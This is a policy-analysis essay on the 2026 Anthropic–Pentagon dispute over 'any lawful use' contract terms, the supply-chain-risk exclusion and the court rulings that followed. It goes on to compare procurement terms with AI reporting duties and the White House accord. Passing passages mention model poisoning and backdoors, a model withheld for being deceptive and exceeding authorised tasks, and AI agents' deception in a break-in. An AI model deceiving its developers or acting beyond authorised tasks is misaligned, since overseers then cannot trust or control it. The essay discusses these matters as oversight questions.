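Anthropic's usage policy for Claude was looser for military users than for commercial customers. By January 2026, the military version allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. The demand became general policy on January 9, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo requiring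 "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Such a term leaves the law as the only limit on what the customer may do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the law was too weak a limit on surveillance because legislators had not written it with AI in mind. If an agency lawfully bought the location records of a million phones, its analysts could follow only a few hundred of the owners, but a model could write a profile of every one. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic's testing had not persuaded the company that Claude was reliable enough to control them safely, and a mistake could kill people.

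The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Commanders would not want to call a supplier during an operation, and a company that grants exceptions case by case is taking part in military decisions. Amodei replied publicly that such decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

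Anthropic's limits were also hard to enforce because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. It would have learned of a breach only by accident or if somebody told it. The government has the same problem with a disclosure term that it cannot check.

### From the deadline to the exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused on February 26, writing that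 Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". GSA took Claude off its shared AI platform, the government's personnel office blocked it, and an Energy Department agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

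The formal decision came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the determinations the next day. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the Pentagon's letters the same day. It sued on March 9 in two courts, one for each of the statutes Hegseth had used. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive one of the determinations until March 19.

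### What each statute lets the government exclude

The statutes have similar names for the danger they address but differ in reach.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence policy act for fiscal 2011, after Congress worried about attacks through imported technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
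| What it can exclude | A supplier's products from national security systems, and from technology that contractors buy for those systems | A supplier's information technology more generally, including software and cloud services |
| The risk it describes | That "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | That any person may do the same, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
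| Where a company challenges it | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

A company has 60 days to bring a challenge under the 2018 law (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Neither statute lets the Pentagon forbid a contractor from buying Claude for its own unrelated business. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of his post.

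Section 3252 also requires the defense secretary to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones the Pentagon considered. The Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

### The August ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 exclusion on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

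Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. She relied mostly on officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the company's risk level rose as it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, but Lin held that it had not proved this.

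She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, since it could easily have corrected the memo's mistakes about how Claude works. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, which is quite different from arguing openly over contract terms. The letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures.

The government won on some points. Lin rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that five agencies, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, had not taken final action against the company. She also repeated that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

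Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed the only brief supporting the government in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is the strongest criticism of the ruling, because a contract limit can constrain an operation even if the supplier never touches the software. But it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to call Anthropic a saboteur.

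### The September ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to pause the exclusion under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a pause would have had judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

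Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under those definitions, the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". The law therefore covers a company that can stop the Pentagon from using a product in some lawful way, even if the company acts openly and on principle.

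The majority also addressed the constitutional claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that they found the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. The judges thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. They left the balancing of risks to the president and the defense secretary.

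Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Based on the same words and the law's legislative history, she concluded that the law was aimed at "nefarious actors" who deliberately use deception to commit subversion. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a certain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

The two rulings conflict less on the statutes than their results suggest. Section 3252 refers to an adversary who may "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law refers to any person who may "manipulate" one, so a judge could accept both rulings' readings of the statutes. The rulings do conflict on retaliation and notice, since both cases arose from the same week of decisions by the same officials.

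Henderson's reading of the 2018 law seems better insofar as "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts usually read the last item in such a list in light of the others. The majority's reading also makes the law very broad, because almost every software licence limits use in some way, so almost every supplier could fall under it if an agency disliked the limit. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

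After September the Pentagon could keep Claude off its own systems, and its contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts. Lin's ruling still protected Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and its unrelated business with defence companies. That distinction may matter less in practice, because it is often simpler for a company to drop a tool than to prove that nobody used it on a defence contract. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

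On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic also accused Hegseth in the petition of skipping the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and a group of former national security officials supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The full court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which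 the court reversed rulings favouring the executive.

### The "black box" argument

Michael did raise a question about visibility in his memo, writing that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". If that was the fear, the government should have wanted information about how Anthropic trained and secured its models.

The government's claim narrowed as the California case went on. On March 17 Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a model before delivering it. Lin found on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and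 that the Pentagon tests each version before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The judges in Washington gave more weight to the opacity of AI. At the hearing in May, Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," and Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (both quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Their opinion noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

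Those findings are compatible with Lin's. Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered, but it shapes the model's behaviour during training, including which requests the model refuses. A customer can find many of these refusals by testing, and could find more by asking the developer what it trained the model to refuse.

Replacing Claude did not solve the opacity problem either, because rival models are just as hard to inspect. The Pentagon could have asked every supplier for a description of trained-in refusals, a log of who can change the training data, and an outside examination of each new version for backdoors. Those terms would have given officials part of each developer's safety evidence, and perhaps some idea of how well it protects its training systems. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures before using section 3252, and these terms are obvious candidates, but Lin found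 no sign that the Pentagon had considered any such measures.

Her account of three months of emails mentions no request for such information. The drafts Michael and Amodei exchanged concerned what the Pentagon could do with Claude. The term "any lawful use" covers none of the seven information items. It also works slightly against visibility, because a developer with no say over a use has less reason to study whether its model is safe for that use and to tell the customer what it finds.

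### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the agreement allows all lawful purposes and also limits surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits are largely tied to existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic's two bans were not. OpenAI presented the deal as safer than Anthropic's. In an internal memo that leaked a few days later, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had negotiated was "safety theater".

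If OpenAI runs its own safeguards on the models it supplies, it has more technical influence over the Pentagon's AI than Anthropic had over Claude, which Anthropic could not alter after delivery. The Pentagon would then have accepted from OpenAI a kind of control that it had called dangerous in Anthropic's case.

The seven companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May were also subject to the January policy, so presumably they all accepted its language. None of the known terms of these deals gives the government new information about training runs, internal use or incidents.

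Civilian agencies nearly adopted the same policy through GSA's March draft clause, but GSA dropped the wording after contractors objected. The contractors did better by objecting together to a published draft than Anthropic did by refusing in a private negotiation, though GSA also had less reason to insist because it doesn't conduct military operations.

### Whether the threat worked

The case can be read as proof of the buyer's power, since each supplier knew that another would take the work. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions before refusing to drop the last two. Its largest rival signed within hours, and others followed. Agencies stopped using Claude within days of a social media post, and contractors began to look for replacements before any court had ruled.

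The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the threat failed against Anthropic. By Anthropic's estimate, full enforcement would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Either it valued the two limits more than that sum, or it expected the courts to weaken the threat, as Lin partly did. A threat also works only if the supplier believes that agreeing will prevent the punishment. Lin read one government filing as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by accepting the terms on February 27, because the Pentagon would still have feared that the company might secretly alter its models.

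The companies that complied also gave up little. OpenAI could describe its agreement as consistent with its own principles, and most of the May signatories don't sell a model under a policy like Anthropic's. Their compliance shows that a buyer can get small concessions from its suppliers, particularly when several of them want the same contract, but not that the Pentagon could have got early access to unreleased models, which would be a much larger concession.

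The government's own behaviour also limited its power. On April 7 Anthropic announced a programme for using its new Mythos model in cyber defence. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, and it later gave government partners access and devoted substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. The Office of Management and Budget reportedly began setting up rules so that agencies could use Mythos. The exclusion was a month old when Anthropic announced the programme, and the D.C. Circuit left it in force the next day.

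From those briefings, officials learned what an unreleased model could do, which is one of the seven items. Anthropic, an excluded supplier, volunteered the information without any contract requiring it, probably because it wanted to repair the relationship and because it, too, was worried about Mythos. The Pentagon's four-month campaign for "any lawful use" produced no comparable information.

### Whether developers will say less

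On the other reading, the Pentagon used its bargaining power to get rights over use and made suppliers warier of being candid with it. Some of the record supports this. In a January email, Amodei justified the two limits by explaining Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which a customer should want to hear about from a developer. One of the reasons for distrust in Michael's later memo was that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" in a military operation. This turned out to be one executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The government also included Amodei's published essay on the risks of AI in the record justifying the exclusion.

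The D.C. Circuit majority treated Claude's refusals as part of the evidence of risk, so a developer that reports which requests its model refuses may be helping to build the case for its own exclusion. At the summer hearing in California, the judge asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

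There is little direct evidence of a chill. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process", and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI risks. Both groups supported Anthropic and were predicting what companies would do. The developers' later conduct suggests otherwise, since OpenAI and Anthropic both let the government review their newest models that summer. But a chill is hard to observe, because a customer who receives a report would not know if an engineer had deleted a doubtful sentence from it.

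The second reading is more convincing about the use of power than about the loss of candour. In February 2026 the Pentagon had more influence over frontier developers than any federal buyer before it, with several companies competing for classified work and one of them under an ultimatum. It used that influence to ask them all for permission rather than information. A request for safety-test reports would have burdened the companies far less than the two bans burdened Anthropic, and Anthropic, which regularly published its safety research, would probably have agreed.

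Future contracts can only partly reduce the risk to candour. A contracting officer can promise not to hold good-faith reports against the supplier, but only in decisions under the contract, such as performance ratings and renewals. The head of the agency holds the power to exclude a supplier under the 2018 law, so a developer should want the same promise in writing from the secretary before it sends its first report.

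## Contract terms compared with a legal duty to report

A developer that fears exclusion can avoid every disclosure term by not selling to the government, but a legal reporting duty would still apply to it. The federal government imposed such a duty on AI developers from October 2023 to January 2025.

### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies had to report:

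- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

The tests of most interest concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Commerce could also ask for other information about safety and reliability.

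The order relied on the Defense Production Act, so Commerce justified the reports on national defence grounds in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment were building AI into their products, so officials needed to know how many companies could make the best models, whether the models behaved reliably and whether an attacker could disable or manipulate them. A customer would have much the same reasons to ask for this information, but the duty also applied to companies that had never sold the government anything.

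On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed quarterly reports, each covering the past quarter and anything planned for the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the reporting thresholds as 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations a second for a computing cluster. A cluster of that size would need about twelve days at full speed to reach the model threshold, or about five weeks at a third of full speed.

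Commerce would have sent follow-up questions after each notification and kept the answers confidential. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to confirm in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed before it could stop filing. A company that didn't file could have been forced to hand over the information or criminally prosecuted, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

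President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Commerce had not finalized the quarterly reporting rule, so the duty's main result was the January 2024 survey. As written, the duty covered training runs, safety tests and the security of model weights well, and it provided some information on unreleased models. It didn't specifically require companies to report incidents, their internal use of models or changes to their safety rules.

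### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

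Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, explain any material change to it within 30 days, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Charnock and colleagues found the contents of these summaries too loosely defined. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its agents' deception met both of those conditions.

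The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to models that developers put on the European market, and its recitals suggest that it doesn't cover a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product.

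A federal contracting officer has no right to see reports under either law, although California may pass incident reports to the federal government. Federal law could also override the state law. In a December 2025 executive order, the White House (2025) directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws. The order didn't specify how demanding that standard should be.

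### The seven information items compared

The table uses the same scale as the earlier scores for OMB's memo and GSA's clause, from 0 (nothing useful) to 2 (reliable knowledge). The two contract columns assume the developer sells directly to an agency. "Current terms" combines every known federal term, though no single contract contains them all, and "strongest terms" combines the additions proposed in earlier sections. Voluntary agreements include testing by CAISI, the White House's review framework and the companies' own publications. The last column assumes Congress enacts the reporting requirements in both the 2023 order and SB 53.

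| Information item | Current federal contract terms | Strongest terms an agency could plausibly obtain | Voluntary agreements | A reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training runs and their scale | 0. No known clause requires notice of a run | 0. An agency can't easily connect a run to its purchase, so reports begin once a model exists | 0. The known agreements concern models, not training plans | 2. Quarterly reports list runs planned for the next six months |
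| Capabilities of unreleased models | 1. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements call for risk forecasts, which the companies write themselves | 2. The developer reports on any stronger model within 30 days of first using it, and offers it to CAISI or explains why not | 1. CAISI tests unreleased models, but a developer can decline to submit one | 1. Test results cover unreleased models but can be months old |
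| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 1. A seven-day notice describes the evaluation behind a change that weakens the product | 2. Reports have minimum contents, and an assessor can compare them with the logs | 1. Developers publish the results they choose | 2. Developers must report red-team results on the listed dangers |
| Use of models inside the company | 0. GSA's clause generally leaves it out | 1. Officials learn that a stronger model is in use, but not how much work it does | 1. Developers publish figures that officials can't compare | 1. California requires summaries of the risks but doesn't fix their contents |
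| Security of model weights | 1. Assessors check the copy that serves agencies, but seldom the developer's other copies | 2. The developer lists every place it keeps the weights and which of them an assessor has checked | 1. Officials may help a willing company protect its data centres | 2. Developers report who holds the weights and how they protect them |
| Incidents, including those away from government systems | 1. Notices cover government data and the services agencies use | 2. The developer reports stolen weights and break-ins by its agents within 72 hours | 1. Companies disclosed several incidents in 2026, some of them months late | 1. California's definition leaves out thefts that injure nobody |
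| Changes in the developer's safety rules | 1. Officials hear only about changes that weaken the delivered product | 2. The developer reports any change to its framework within seven days | 1. Developers publish their frameworks but can change them when they like | 2. Large developers must publish and explain material changes |
| Total out of 14 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 11 |

The scores are rough, and another scorer could easily move either 11 by a point or two. But the near tie is plausible, because officials can learn about as much from a good contract with a developer as they would from a reporting duty. The contract is worse for learning about training runs but better for incidents and unreleased models, because an agency can write a broader definition than California's legislature did and can ask for hands-on testing.

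The big difference is coverage. The duty's score applies to every American developer above the threshold, while the contract's score falls to 0 for a developer that doesn't sign. If three of five frontier developers accepted the strongest terms, the average across all five would be 6.6. Even this average assumes that an agency could get every term at once, which no agency has come close to doing.

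### A developer that sells nothing to the government

Suppose a company with no federal customers plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, starting on October 1, 2027. No contract term would apply to the company. Flowdown wouldn't reach it either, because a cloud company has reason to pass on federal duties only for models that its federal customers use. Under the proposed quarterly rule, the company's report for April to June would have covered everything planned up to December 31, so Commerce would have learned about the run that summer. CAISI could then have asked to test the model.

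Most of the largest American developers now sell to the government, so a developer without a federal contract is most likely to be a new company or one that the government has driven away. Neither contract terms nor a legal duty to report covers every developer. The 2024 proposal applied to companies organised under American law and to people in the United States, so a Chinese laboratory that posted its weights online from Beijing would not have had to report to Commerce. The European Act can cover such a laboratory if it puts the model on the European market.

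### A powerful model used only inside the company

Model C, the internal research model in the earlier example, is more capable than anything its developer sells. GSA's clause doesn't cover it, and the stronger wording proposed earlier would cover it only if the developer had accepted that wording.

Under the 2023 order, officials would have learned that the training run was planned and how Model C scored in red-team tests, but not necessarily that the model was writing the company's code. California's quarterly summary should mention the risk, perhaps in a sentence. The European Act might not apply, although an official could argue that a model that writes training software for commercial products is essential to those products.

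A threshold based on computing power can also miss such a model. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers improved reasoning models through large-scale training after the original run, and that many earlier thresholds would have missed these models although they were plainly at the frontier. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 4 × 10^25 on later training. Neither stage alone reaches 10^26, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^26, which is why California's way of counting is better.

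Ball would regulate the company rather than the model. Oversight would cover the company's research practices, its approach to security, and every model it develops for internal or public use. This would suit Model C much better than any rule that starts with a product. Procurement can come close because agencies already judge whether a supplier is reliable as a company, but they have to connect each question to what they are buying.

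Developers have offered some voluntary access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same first step. An evaluator with that access could see Model C at work but would have no duty to tell the government. The paper also points out that evaluators can warn but can't stop anything.

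### A model held back after poor results

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, then shelved it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on September 28. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI takes part in government reviews, so it may have told officials privately before September 28, but no known contract term required it to.

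GSA's clause wasn't yet in force, and it wouldn't have helped if it had been. Its notice of weaker guardrails applies to a model the agency already has, and a shelved model never becomes a successor that the agency can try out.

The existing reporting duties would have done little better. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report only when they release a model, and poor behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count as an incident. The European Act mainly covers models that reach the market. Under the 2024 proposal, Commerce would have known months earlier that OpenAI was training the model, and could have asked about it. But the report covering July to September would have arrived after the quarter ended, so officials would have first read about the poor results in the newspaper.

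The proposed contract wording might have produced a report sooner. If OpenAI's staff had started using the model by August 28, a safety report would have been due by September 27, the day before the news. That report could still have missed later results. A better rule, in a contract or a statute, would give a developer seven days to explain any decision to delay or cancel a release because of safety results.

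OpenAI did what officials would want when it withheld a model that had failed its tests, but under such a rule, a company that expected trouble for reporting a decision like that might test less thoroughly. The rule should therefore keep the notice confidential and bar the government from using it against the company.

### The case for relying on purchasing

Tillipman provides much of the case for purchasing, although she distrusts the result. Purchasing needs no new statute. The government is also the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and decides who can do federal business, a combination no ordinary customer has. She also notes that OpenAI promised to comply with the June 2026 order within days, partly because the big developers already sell to the government and want to sell more.

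Contract terms are also politically easier to adopt than a legal duty to report. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) suggests that the administration wanted visibility into advanced models without a formal approval process, and contract terms fit that preference. Tillipman expects the coalition that stopped the first signing ceremony to have much less influence over thousands of separate solicitations than over one visible regulation.

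Contracting is clearly faster than passing a new law, but not clearly faster than requiring reports under an existing one. An agency can add an evaluation factor to one solicitation within weeks. However, GSA's clause took effect 227 days after its first draft appeared, while Commerce's mandatory survey took 88 days. The 2023 order was fast because it relied on an existing statute, though that carried a legal risk, given Ball and Frazier's doubts about the Act.

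Agencies can also use contracts to ask for details that suit a particular use. The Department of Veterans Affairs could ask how a model responds to suicidal patients, and Cyber Command could ask how it handles malicious code. Ball objects to model thresholds because a legal definition of the frontier soon covers ordinary products, and he doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. An agency can avoid this problem by naming the model it is buying in the contract.

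Contract terms can also affect the wider market. Agencies can't easily judge a frontier model themselves, so Tillipman expects a record of government evaluation to become a credential even where no solicitation requires one. Some terms are written to cover companies beyond the contractor. The Energy Department's 2026 clause on unbiased AI applies to subcontractors at every tier, so a developer could have to meet it without signing a federal contract.

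In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) group procurement with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence. They argue that these mechanisms enforce themselves, because a company that ignores them loses money, and that standard disclosures would make all four work better. An insurer could price a policy using a test report that an agency had requested, but not if the report was confidential to the government. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

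### Objections and replies

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three steps toward control of frontier AI. A laboratory can first publish its decisions on its own, then sign a contract giving an outsider the authority to stop it. Finally, a law can keep the laboratory from leaving the arrangement. Their contract is with a supervisor rather than a customer, but a federal buyer has the same problem, since a supplier can decline to renew.

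Tillipman replies that contractors rarely walk away but fight over the terms. GSA's experience supports her, because industry stayed and GSA scaled back its clause. The more common danger is therefore that everyone signs a weak term. But Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's language shows that a developer will sometimes accept exclusion.

**Terms vary and stay secret.** Tillipman calls contracts an opaque, vendor-by-vendor channel that does little to constrain the government's own use of AI. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), public-interest groups made a similar complaint about the White House's review framework, telling the president that it "must be public". Defenders of secrecy can fairly answer that developers will disclose more in confidence. Commerce's 2024 proposal would also have kept developers'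 reports confidential, but Commerce published the proposed rule for comment, so rivals, researchers and Congress could see what companies would have to report. GSA could do the same with contracts by publishing its questions in a standard clause and keeping the answers confidential.

**The buyer has a stake in the product.** Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate companies they also depend on for their operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. An agency whose staff use an assistant every day has a reason not to find fault with it, as PBGC had with its critical software.

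Tillipman's plan to have CAISI set the standards and outside assessors run the tests would remove much of the conflict, because CAISI doesn't buy models. Commerce would still face political pressure to favour American developers, and it would face the same pressure if it received mandatory reports.

**Conditions change with administrations.** NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum that was less than two years old, according to an analysis published by Mondaq. Policy has also changed within a single term. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a shift from a hands-off approach in July 2025 to restrictions in June 2026. OMB's cancellation of the software attestation also shows that conditions can be withdrawn.

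But the 2023 reporting duty disappeared faster than any of these contract programmes, because it too rested on an executive order. Tillipman argues that federal security frameworks outlast the administrations that create them, and FedRAMP, which began under President Obama, supports this. A signed three-year contract would also have stayed in force after January 20, 2025 unless an official changed it. The objection is an argument for a statute over an executive order, and Congress could pass a statute about purchasing as easily as one about reporting.

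**Officials can use purchasing power for purposes other than learning what developers are doing.** Tillipman's examples include the order against "woke" AI, NSPM-11's instruction to end contracts and the 2025 certifications on diversity programmes. Anthropic's exclusion is the most serious case.

Officials can abuse a regulator's powers as well. Ball argues against a central AI regulator partly on grounds of political economy. He would have the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers instead. Developers could opt in to gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the legal basis of the 2023 reporting duty, against Anthropic.

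Still, this objection is stronger against purchasing than against a statute. Congress can list the questions officials may ask and limit what they do with the answers, and a court can hold them to the list, whereas a contract negotiation has no such list. Ball's plan offers a benefit that developers without federal customers would also want, but a company could decline it, just as it can refuse to sell to the government.

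### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord has four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

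*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that codifying the measures may eventually make sense. President Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The subtitle of *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

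The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- by December 31, 2026, each company forms a team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical controls;
- by January 31, 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee.

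The auditors have no deadline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic. The objection about a buyer's stake therefore applies here too.

The accord covers more of what happens inside a company than any federal contract does. Its controls during training should cover Model C, and should have covered GPT-6.1 Astra. They also bind signatories, at least morally, whether or not they sell to the government. But the auditors and internal teams report to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government anything, so the accord could produce excellent evidence that officials don't see.

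Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a useful test for promises of this kind. A company should name the person who decides, give a date and a number that outsiders can measure, and identify a power to stop that someone has used or tested. The accord now has dates, but its published commitments include none of the other three. They also ask whether the checker is "neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it", and under the accord the company hires the auditor. They note, however, that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised and only later became binding by statute.

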